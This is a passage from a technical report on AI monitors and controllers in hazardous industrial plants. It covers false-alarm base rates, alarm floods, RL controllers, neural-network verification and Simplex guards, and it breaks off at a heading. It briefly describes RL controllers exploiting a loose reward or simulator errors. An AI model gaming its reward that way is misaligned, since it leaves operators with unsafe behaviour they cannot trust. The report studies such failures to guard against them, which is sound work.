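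The unrealistic frequency of anomalies matters most for the reactor. In the five other benchmarks that Lyu used, 2% to 10% of points were typically anomalous, while the reactor is disturbed for less than 0.008% of the year. Suppose a detector flags every anomalous minute and one normal minute in 1,000. If 10% of minutes were anomalous, 99% of flagged minutes would be real anomalies, but at the reactor only 7% would be. A plant owner would learn more from the number of false alarms a month, the share of disturbances missed, and the delay before each alarm.

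### Can a monitor do harm?

A poor monitor can be worse than none, even though it does not control equipment and operators keep all the instruments they had before. Alarms take time to deal with, and operators may change how they work once they have a monitor.

Standards for alarm systems assume that operators' time is limited. IChemE Safety Centre summarises the limits in the international standard IEC 62682, the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of engineering equipment users. The table gives the main limits for one operator's console. These limits come from editions that predate the current fourth edition of the EEMUA guide, published in November 2024 (EEMUA, 2024).

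| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Plants often exceed this rate. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry, and ten in ten minutes is manageable only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

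An allowance of one alarm every ten minutes is 52,560 alarms a year. The reactor monitor's 526 false alarms would use only 1% of that, so an owner could meet the target for average alarm rate even if almost all of the monitor's alarms were false. With 100 such monitors, false alarms alone would use the whole allowance.

At the Toledo refinery, operators received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that excessive alarms contributed to delays and errors in their response. That is about 52 alarms every ten minutes, or about ten per operator if five operators had shared them evenly. The alarm problem did not depend on AI, and it was only part of the cause because the refinery had several other problems that day. The refinery's owner has since adopted EEMUA guidance and, according to the Board, now tracks consoles that exceed a set number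 of alarms in ten minutes.

False alarms can do harm even without an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators with a poor alarm system stop believing its alarms and habitually ignore them. This practitioners' guidance gives no figure for how many real alarms operators ignore. At the reactor, as calculated earlier, even one mishandled real alarm in 100 would be too many, however good the monitor.

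A reliable monitor creates a different risk, because operators may stop looking for disturbances themselves. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skill to operate equipment without it. Skitka's students made such omission errors when their flight aid failed to report an event. Sometimes the design of the work removes human checks. In the weld-inspection proposal described earlier, a radiographer would review only a sample of the films that the AI had cleared.

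Without a monitor, reactor operators who notice 80% of disturbances miss 0.4 a year, which means a runaway every two and a half years. Adding a monitor that misses one disturbance in 400 reduces this to one in 1,000 years. If the operators then stop looking altogether, there is a runaway every 200 years, which falls short of the target but is still far better than having no monitor. But if the operators stop looking and the monitor misses more than one disturbance in five, the reactor has more runaways than it did without the monitor. The monitor set to one false alarm a month in the earlier table misses one in 5.6, so relying on it alone would be only slightly better than having no monitor.

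Unnecessary responses can also cause harm. CISA and ASD's ACSC list needless downtime and safety incidents among the possible results of AI alarm errors. A shutdown followed by a restart also has its own hazards. Managers could postpone maintenance because of a monitor's wear predictions, as in the earlier turbine example.

### An AI alarm beside a conventional one

Owners will often add an AI monitor to a conventional alarm that sounds when one reading crosses a fixed limit. If operators respond to either alarm, the combined system misses a disturbance only when both fail. As with an assistant and its operator, the benefit depends on how independent the two alarms' failures are.

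Suppose the AI and the conventional alarm each miss one disturbance in 20. If their failures are independent, both miss one disturbance in 400, which meets the reactor's limit. If the AI misses half of the disturbances that the conventional alarm misses, both miss one in 40, and the reactor has a runaway every 100 years. If they always fail together, adding the AI prevents no further runaways.

False alarms add up unless they happen at the same time. Two alarms that each sound falsely once a month would give operators up to 24 false alarms a year. Alerting operators only when both alarms agree would remove most of the false ones, but if the alarms' misses were independent, the pair would miss almost one disturbance in ten.

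Several instruments can miss the same hazard, as happened with the drum at Toledo. The drum was nearly 15 feet tall, but all three of its level instruments measured only the bottom six feet. One was calibrated for a denser liquid than naphtha, so its reading levelled off at about 67% when its range was full and, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, never reached its highest alarm point. A model trained only on those three readings would have had no direct evidence of liquid above six feet. Adding the measured flow of naphtha into the tower upstream would have given the model a different source of evidence.

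### A monitor for hydrogen leaks

Some ships use hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless, and it can burn at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. While a ship takes on fuel, an automatic emergency shutdown closes the valves if the concentration reaches 4%. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI monitor designed to forecast the concentration and warn operators before it reaches that level, so that they can reduce the flow or start ventilation. Detailed physical simulations could make the same forecast but take hours.

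For the first ten seconds after any sensor reads more than 0.9% hydrogen, seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate, and the system averages their estimates. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, then forecasts the concentration at points throughout the space. Operators see the forecast and its uncertainty and decide what to do.

Flehmig and colleagues used data from 22 experiments and ten simulations of leaks in a 5.8-metre channel with 29 sensors. Six of the simulations reproduced experiments, so there were only 26 different cases. On four tests held out of training, the concentration forecast had an average error of 1.8 percentage points when the model received the true leak rate. Nobody would know the true rate in service, and with the rate that the networks estimated, the average error was 2.5 points, more than half the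 4% shutdown threshold.

The 95% uncertainty ranges were cautious, containing 99% of the measurements. But they were 12.8 percentage points wide on average, which would often leave an operator unsure whether the gas would reach 4%. Plant operators would also need to know how often the system would warn them in time and how often it would raise false alarms, which these measures of error don't show.

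The networks performed worst on the largest leaks. Above one gram a second, where they had little training data, they severely underestimated the leak rate, so the system would forecast too little hydrogen when the danger was greatest. Flehmig and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the system advisory, with an independent shutdown that uses no AI. They also propose a guard that flags unfamiliar inputs, but have not yet developed it in detail.

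Time is another difficulty. In the experiments, concentrations rose quickly for about 50 to 100 seconds and then levelled off. After the ten seconds needed to estimate the leak rate, an operator might have about a minute to act. That may be enough to switch on a fan, but alarm guidance allows ten minutes for a full response.

The AI system reads copies of the signals from the shutdown system's own sensors. It can give a warning earlier than the shutdown system, but if the sensors fail to detect the gas, both will miss it. The shutdown system is independent, so errors in the model don't affect it, but they can still affect the decisions operators make earlier. An operator who sees a low forecast during a severe leak may wait before starting the ventilation or pressing the shutdown button. Flehmig and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, and the effect on operators' decisions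 would need a separate trial.

### Predicting equipment failure

Predictive maintenance uses trends in vibration, temperature or other readings to decide when a part needs attention, so that staff can replace it shortly before it would fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the analysis of stored plant data for this purpose as a typical use of AI in operational technology.

The base-rate problem is often milder here than for alarms, because parts wear slowly and the monitor can check them less often. Suppose a site has 100 pumps, five of which would fail each year without attention, and a model checks each pump once a week. With the same false-alarm chance of one in 1,000 per check, it would raise about five false alerts a year. If it also caught all five failures, about half of its alerts would be right. A false alert would usually lead to an inspection, and nobody would have to respond within 20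 minutes.

Lead time still matters, though on a different scale. If a replacement pump takes three weeks to arrive, a correct prediction made ten days before the failure is too late to avoid an outage. A prediction made a year ahead may lead staff to discard a pump with most of its life left. An average error in days can hide this difference because it treats early and late predictions alike.

The main obstacle to testing such a model is a shortage of failures. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of failures, engineers would need to see it catch 29 in a row. The site with 100 pumps would take almost six years to produce 29 failures, even if staff did no preventive maintenance. If good maintenance cut failures to one a year, it would take 29 years. Flehmig and colleagues faced the same shortage with hydrogen leaks, which they describe as "rare by design", and large destructive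 experiments are expensive.

Replacing parts before they fail also removes evidence of when they would have failed. If staff replace every pump after two years, the records show only that most pumps last at least two years. A model trained on those records may learn when staff replace pumps instead of when pumps fail. And if staff replace a pump because the model predicted a failure, nobody can observe whether it would have failed, so ten alerts followed by ten replacements and no breakdowns don't show whether the alerts were correct.

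Staff can get some of this evidence by dismantling the pumps they remove and recording the wear. They can also run cheap pumps to failure where a breakdown would do no harm, or wear pumps out on a test rig, although a rig may not reproduce the plant's liquids and operating pattern. Alerts will still look less accurate if the programme succeeds in reducing failures. If better lubrication cut the site's failures from five a year to one while false alerts stayed at five a year, the share of correct alerts would fall from a half to a sixth, even though the model was no less accurate.

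## Controllers: AI that acts on a physical process

A controller works in a closed loop, meaning that its output changes the process and so affects its next input. If it opens a reactor's cooling valve slightly too little, it reads a slightly higher temperature a second later and must choose its next action from that state. Small errors can accumulate and delays can destabilise the loop, so a model that performs well on stored records may still control a plant badly.

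### Accumulated error and delay

Tests on stored records hide accumulation because the real plant produced every temperature in them, so a mistake on one row has no effect on the next. Suppose the reactor's controller supplies slightly too little cooling, enough to add 0.1 °C each minute. If d is the deviation from the set point and a is the factor by which an existing deviation grows or shrinks in a minute, then

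next d = a × d + 0.1

If the plant partly corrects itself (*a* = 0.9), the deviation levels off at 1 °C. If *a* = 1, it reaches 2 °C after 20 minutes. A reaction that releases more heat as it warms can push *a* above 1. At *a* = 1.1, the deviation is 5.7 °C after 20 minutes and 44 °C after 40. The controller makes the same error each minute in all three cases, so its score on stored records would be the same.

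A trained model may fail to stop a rise in temperature that a good controller would stop, because the model's own errors can take the plant to temperatures that were rare in its training data, where it is likely to make larger errors.

Delay causes a different problem, overcorrection. Suppose a controller corrects 80% of the measured deviation every minute. With current readings, a reactor that is 10 °C too hot is 2 °C too hot after one minute and 0.4 °C after two. If the readings are two minutes old, the controller keeps cooling after the excess heat has gone. The reactor is 15.6 °C too cold after six minutes and 21.5 °C too hot after ten, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, correcting more than about 62% a minute makes the loop unstable. Correcting only 20% would keep the loop stable, but the controller would respond more slowly to disturbances.

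The delay may come from a slow sensor, a network or the model's own computing time. A larger model that predicts more accurately could therefore control the reactor worse if it takes longer to run.

### Narrow control and planning

A controller that moves one valve within a fixed range is fairly easy to analyse, because engineers can work out what happens at both ends of the range and how fast the valve can travel between them. A planning controller might also choose the reactor's feed rate, the pump speeds and the share of cooling water that goes to a neighbouring unit. With 12 settings and only ten levels for each, it would have a trillion combinations at every step. Slowing a pump and raising the feed rate might each be safe alone but dangerous together.

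Planning controllers usually choose set points every few minutes, while conventional controllers beneath them make the rapid adjustments. This reduces the risk from delay, but the conventional controllers will also follow a bad set point accurately.

### Reinforcement learning

Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning. Adelard define it as giving a model a goal, in the form of a reward function, and leaving it to find a solution that maximises the reward. At each step, the controller receives readings from the plant, chooses an action and earns a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns readings into actions, to increase the expected value of

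r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Choosing γ can be a safety decision. If the reactor's controller acts once a second and γ is 0.99, a penalty for a runaway 20 minutes ahead keeps about six millionths of its weight. Training would then do almost nothing to discourage an action that saves cooling water now and causes a runaway later. At 0.9999, the penalty keeps 89% of its weight, but training becomes harder because the algorithm has to work out which of 1,200 actions was responsible.

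The reward can also be misleading. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma (electrically charged gas). The controller had to start with a small plasma touching the wall and move it into a shape that the magnetic fields hold clear of the wall. A controller could get a good reward by simply keeping the plasma against the wall, so the researchers added a reward for making the move. The trained controller then stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified, which they think made the move smoother and more stable.

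### From simulator to plant

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, including bad ones, so engineers cannot train a controller from scratch on a hazardous plant. They can train it in a simulator, but it may then learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulated cooling valve responds instantly and the real one sticks for ten seconds, a controller that relies on last-second corrections will score well in training and fail at the plant.

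Better simulators can narrow the gap. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that engineers trained in simulation and used on DIII-D, an American tokamak. The controller reached its targets from the first experiment without further tuning. Its developers found that control quality depended significantly on whether the simulator reproduced changes in the plasma's internal properties as well as its magnetic shape.

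Plant records are an alternative to a simulator, but they mostly contain the previous controller's actions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by retraining their model every day on all the data collected so far. Their controller also occasionally chose actions with uncertain results to learn more about them. A shopping centre's cooling plant can tolerate some of these experiments, but the example reactor cannot. Retraining also changes the model every day, and Adelard think it is probably infeasible in most cases to show that every such change is safe.

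### Data centres and commercial buildings

Google's data-centre cooling system began as an AI assistant and became a controller. It first recommended settings, and data-centre managers decided whether to use them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. In 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators had found the recommendations too laborious to carry out.

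Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the actions it selects to the data centre. Its improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. The baseline was each site's performance before AI control, so changes in weather, workload or equipment may explain part of the gain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics also faulted the earlier 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

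Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. A local control system then checks them again, and conventional rules take over if the AI breaks a limit or an operator switches it off. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings. Gamble and Gao describe the operation as safe and dependable, but they don't report how often temperatures exceeded a limit or how often the conventional rules took over. Their figures are therefore evidence of the system's performance but not of its safety, although the design may well be safe.

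Luo and colleagues made a stronger comparison in live experiments at a university and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. One method alternated daily between the AI and the existing rule-based controller, so that both faced similar weather. Energy use was about 9% lower under the AI at one site and 13% lower at the other. Heat stored in a building overnight might still carry some of one controller's effect into the next day.

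Their system considered 100,000 possible actions at a time. An ensemble of neural networks predicted energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits, such as temperatures. For a quantity with an upper limit u, the system kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the disagreement between the networks, and α sets the safety margin. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the plant within limits only if the predictions are correct, and their application allowed a few small violations. The networks could also agree with one another and all be wrong, which would make σ small just when the plant needed a wide margin. The building's management system therefore made its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it on.

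*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe the system's core algorithm as similar to their own. Whether the system is called reinforcement learning matters little for safety, because a trained model's predictions determine what the equipment does either way.

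More recent results are similar in kind. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported energy savings of 14% to 21% at a working data centre, using a controller trained on past records. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. One study in the review measured violations of temperature limits, which is more useful safety evidence for a plant owner than another figure for energy saved. Training the controller to imitate an existing one, then correcting its unsafe actions, reduced violations far more than penalising violations in the reward.

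### A chemical plant and fusion experiments

In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that a reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. ENEOS Materials, which took over the JSR business, adopted the controller in 2023. The trial was good evidence that the method could do a job that previously needed manual valve adjustments. But 35 days without a dangerous failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures occur less often than about once every 12 days. The example reactor needs far stronger evidence than that.

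Tokamaks are a harder control problem because the plasma changes within milliseconds. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues shaped the plasma in TCV, a Swiss research tokamak, with a controller trained in simulation. According to Adishchev and colleagues, researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to magnetic control on the DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U tokamaks. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with a related method, but leaves routine operation for future work.

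Adishchev and colleagues tested their own controller on 1,024 simulated start-ups of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The controller moved the plasma into the intended kind of shape in 86% of them and kept it there until the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. Most failures involved high currents, which the researchers think may be unachievable without extra heating. For target currents of 300 to 350 kiloamperes, the controller held the shape to the end in 28% of runs, compared with about 74% for lower targets. A conventional controller, rather than the AI, kept the plasma vertically stable throughout.

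The 1,024 cases cover a wide range of targets, but all ran in the simulator used to train the controller and started from the same initial plasma. They therefore provide little evidence of how it would perform on the real machine. The DIII-D experiments are stronger evidence because they were run on the real machine. However, losing the plasma in an experimental tokamak usually ruins only one experiment, whereas a runaway reaction in a chemical reactor is unacceptable.

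### Formal verification of a neural network

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification, the kind of mathematical proof mentioned earlier, can cover every input in a stated range. Many networks use a function called relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A tiny network with one input shows how a proof works:

y = relu(2x − 1) + relu(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1

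Suppose a controller closes a reactor's cooling valve at speed y, which is the sum of two parts that both depend on x. Engineers must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, finds the range of each part and adds the ranges. Each part ranges from 0 to 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for y and fails to prove the limit. The true range is 0.5 to 1. The method overestimates the maximum of y because it adds the maximums of the two parts, although one occurs at x = 1 and the other at x = 0.

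Splitting the input range in two gives a better answer.

| Range of x | relu(2x − 1) | relu(1 − x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

The two halves together cover every input, and y cannot exceed 1.5 in either, so the proof is complete. Splitting the upper half again at 0.75 lowers the bound to 1.25. A verifier can also track how both parts depend on x. Above 0.5, neither relu changes its input, so y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which gives the exact maximum of 1.

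In a larger network, each relu either cuts off its input or passes it on, so 300 relus have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by calculating bounds for large groups of inputs and splitting only the groups whose bounds are too loose. If a verifier runs out of time, the result is "unknown", which does not mean the network is unsafe.

### The ACAS Xu networks

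Much verification research has used an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action. The original design looked up each recommendation in tables that took up over two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that designers replaced the tables with 45 neural networks that take up about three megabytes, but had no proof that the new version would always prevent a collision.

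Researchers began with properties of single recommendations. One such property is that the network will recommend a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Checking ten of these properties, some of them on all 45 networks, gives 186 questions. Some originally took days to answer, and others went unanswered. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools have now answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

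A correct recommendation at one moment does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because the system issues a new one every second and the result depends on how the aircraft moves in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of recommendations and aircraft motion. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed, so better sensors or faster pilots could not fix any unsafe behaviour they found.

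They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each group of such states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether the networks would have issued the command needed to reach the later state. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or they reached a starting position with the aircraft more than 11 miles apart. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any near-collision they found on the original networks.

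The method usually found a real near-collision within a minute. In one case, one aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back. Average results can hide such cases because a system may prevent many collisions while causing a few new ones.

Random simulation was much less effective at finding these cases. When the aircraft's heights were converging, it produced an average of one near-collision in about 21 million encounters. In 150 million such encounters, the fastest protected aircraft to have a near-collision was flying at 343 feet per second, while Bak and Tran's method found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

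They did prove safety for a restricted version, in which the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the inputs are rounded. The proof involved checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. It doesn't apply to the original networks without rounding, but designers could build the rounding into the product. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) also accounts for the aircraft's motion and proves safety for two simplified systems based on early versions of the ACAS X family.

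### Proofs that a loop is stable

Engineers can also prove properties of the whole loop by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is smallest at the target and falls at every step. For the reactor, it might combine how far the temperature is from the set point with how fast the temperature is changing. If a verifier proves that the quantity falls from every state in some region around the target, the plant will move towards the target and stay in that region. The proof holds for any length of time, and engineers don't have to simulate the plant's future behaviour to get it.

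One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns a Lyapunov function for a small drone's controller. Two tools settled all 80 questions, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12, while the next best settled nine. The questions model the drone's motion with another small neural network trained to imitate it. The proofs therefore apply to that network, and engineers would need separate evidence of how closely it matches a real drone.

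### The size and kind of network

The competition is a fair guide to what current verifiers can do. The table shows some of the results Ladner and colleagues reported. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Questions settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone stable | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu recommendations | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
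| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Choosing power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Sorting images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The organisers of the image task had removed the easiest questions. A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to prove something about it, because the range of inputs also matters. The competition included an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. A controller for the example reactor might have a dozen inputs and a few thousand parameters, well within the size these tools handle. But its owner would want a proof for every combination of readings in the operating domain, a much wider range than small changes around one recorded example.

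Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, are harder to verify. Designers deliberately shrank the competition's image transformers to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The competition's language task tested a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that sorts a language model's numerical summaries of sentences. A proof about that classifier does not cover text the language model might generate or commands it might issue.

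Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. One tool, an early prototype, accounted for 955 of these errors, but the overall winner also had one. The second-placed tool, written in two months largely with an AI coding assistant, had none on the main set of tasks. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check, which would reduce the need to trust any one tool.

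### What a proof leaves out

A proof about the reactor's controller takes the sensor readings as given. Suppose engineers prove that the cooling valve opens fully whenever the measured temperature exceeds 95 °C. If the sensor reads 6 °C too low, the reactor can reach 101 °C before the valve opens fully, even though the proof is correct. Engineers can allow for sensor errors of up to 2 °C by proving the property for a wider range of readings, but they still need another way to detect larger errors.

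The model of the plant can also be wrong. A proof that the controller corrects every disturbance within 20 minutes relies on equations for the heat of reaction, the flow of water and the movement of the valve. If the pipes foul and the real flow falls below the range in the equations, the proof no longer applies. Repeating the verification with the old equations would still succeed, because the network has not changed.

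The property being verified may be wrong or incomplete. A verifier could prove that a controller respects the mistaken 120 °C limit described earlier, or that it holds the temperature within its band, even if doing so wears out the valve.

Finally, many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the plant's computer rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules because rounding could make a counterexample close to a limit valid on one computer and invalid on another. Engineers can reduce the risk by proving that the network meets a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs, and by verifying the exact version of the network they install.

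These omissions determine how much a proof contributes to the reactor's reliability. Suppose a proof rules out a runaway while the sensor, valve and cooling flow stay within stated limits. If one of them goes outside its limits once in 50 years and nothing else prevents a runaway, the reactor has a runaway every 50 years, 20 times the tolerable rate. To meet the target, the plant would have to detect and safely handle at least 19 in 20 of those faults.

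## Guards and fallbacks around an AI component

A proof about a controller holds only while the plant stays within the proof's assumptions, and most trained controllers have no such proof. Engineers can also use runtime assurance, in which a guard checks each action while the plant runs and a fallback is ready to take over. This works with any controller, including a person, because the guard checks only the action, not how the controller chose it.

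### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple controller that engineers trust to keep the plant safe. Switching logic decides which of the two controls the plant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that works as follows:

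1. The advanced controller reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. The switching logic predicts the state that the plant would reach after that action.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the plant safe from that state.
4. If so, the proposed action goes to the actuator. If not, the simple controller acts instead.

The switching logic has to keep the plant in recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep it safe from then on. Checking only that the predicted state is within the plant's limits would not be enough. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

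Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or the guard can simulate the simple controller's response at every step. Calculating them in advance leaves little computing to do while the plant runs, but it may be impossible for a complex plant, and the methods often find only some of them. Simulation works better for complex plants, but its forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

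The switching logic also needs a rule for returning control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes switching back once the system is safe and stable. If the example reactor's guard took over at 90 °C and returned control at 89.9 °C, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds and wear out the valve. Engineers can prevent this by returning control only at, say, 85 °C, or only after an operator has found the cause.

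### The switching margin

Suppose the reactor must stay below 100 °C and its temperature can rise by at most 2 °C a minute. The guard takes one minute to detect a dangerous rise, and the fallback's extra cooling takes four minutes to stop it. The temperature can therefore keep rising for five minutes after it crosses the guard's threshold:

margin = fastest rise × (detection time + cooling time) = 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 °C

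The guard must act at 90 °C, 10 °C below the limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a similar general rule, in which the margin depends on how fast the system's state can change and on the time between checks.

The calculation assumes a steady rise. If the reaction speeds up as it warms, so that the rise grows by 10% each minute, the temperature climbs 12.2 °C in the same five minutes. If the sensor might read 2 °C too low, the margin needs to be another 2 °C wider.

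A threshold set for the fastest rise is lower than necessary most of the time. When the temperature is rising by only 0.5 °C a minute, the guard could safely trigger as late as 97.5 °C. A guard that also measures the rate of rise can use this higher threshold, but it then depends on measuring that rate correctly.

### Barrier functions

A Simplex guard switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It is a function h of the plant's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require each action u to satisfy

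ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The plant may approach the boundary, but it must do so more slowly the closer it gets, and at the boundary it must not move outwards. A plant that starts in the safe region and obeys this condition stays there.

For the reactor, h could be 100 − T, where T is the temperature, and α(h) could be 0.2h per minute. The temperature could then rise by at most 2 °C a minute at 90 °C, 1 °C a minute at 95 °C, and not at all at 100 °C. The guard applies the permitted action closest to the one the AI proposed. If the AI's valve position at 95 °C would let the temperature rise by 1.5 °C a minute, the guard opens the valve just far enough to slow the rise to 1 °C a minute.

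This works only if an action that satisfies the condition is always available. The example reactor's cooling takes four minutes to stop a temperature rise, so opening the valve at 99 °C would be too late. Engineers would need a more complicated h that also accounts for the rate of rise and the state of the cooling loop, and such functions are harder to find.

Errors in the plant model also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, with disturbances, the condition guarantees only that the system stays within a region larger than the safe one. If unexpected heat from the reaction added 0.4 °C a minute, the reactor could settle at 102 °C. Designing the guard for a limit of 98 °C would keep the reactor within its real limit of 100 °C.

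Hobbs and colleagues describe smooth corrections as an advantage of barrier functions over switching. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites chattering (rapid, repeated changes of action) as a problem with barrier-function filters, and favours Simplex for systems with limited computing power.

### Guards on inputs, internal state and outputs

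Both designs check the AI's output against its effect on the plant. The caps on valve positions and set points described earlier are simpler output guards. Adelard note that tight limits are easier to enforce but lose some of the benefit of using AI. They also distinguish the region where the plant is safe from the region where the AI is effective. An optimiser that wastes cooling water may be safe, so a guard that checks only safety would not stop it.

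An input guard checks the readings before the model uses them. Flehmig and colleagues propose one for their hydrogen-leak system that checks the data's format, range and integrity. Such checks can miss unusual combinations of readings. At the reactor, a fully open valve and a low cooling flow may each be within the normal range, but together they suggest a blocked line.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs unlike those in the training data, including unusual combinations. Some methods use the model's internal state, such as a confidence value produced with each answer. Others test whether the answer changes when the input changes slightly. Adelard warn that a confidence value is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. The value usually comes from the model itself, so a fault that makes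 the answer wrong may also make the confidence value wrong.

Detection methods also assume that the training data has the same distribution as the data in service, and some reduce the model's accuracy. A model can also give wrong answers on familiar inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe image classifiers that change their answer after alterations too small for a person to see. Suppose the reactor's AI causes ten dangerous excursions a year, and half of them follow unfamiliar inputs. A detector that caught 80% of that half would still leave six.

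Adelard conclude that engineers should not rely heavily on out-of-distribution detection at present. Engineers can instead define a narrower operating domain that conventional software can check, such as a single approved feedstock for the reactor. They can also control the surroundings, for example by installing lights so that a camera always has a clear view.

### Guards in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters guards a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

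Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

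ASTM International's standard F3269 applies runtime assurance to unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues call it the first ASTM standard to cover runtime assurance and say that its second version also allows for designs other than Simplex. The standard includes an arrangement with several fallbacks for different hazards, and these can conflict. For example, an aircraft might have to climb to avoid the ground and turn to stay out of forbidden airspace. One design handles the most critical hazard first, so the aircraft may enter the forbidden airspace.

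### When the AI's reliability still matters

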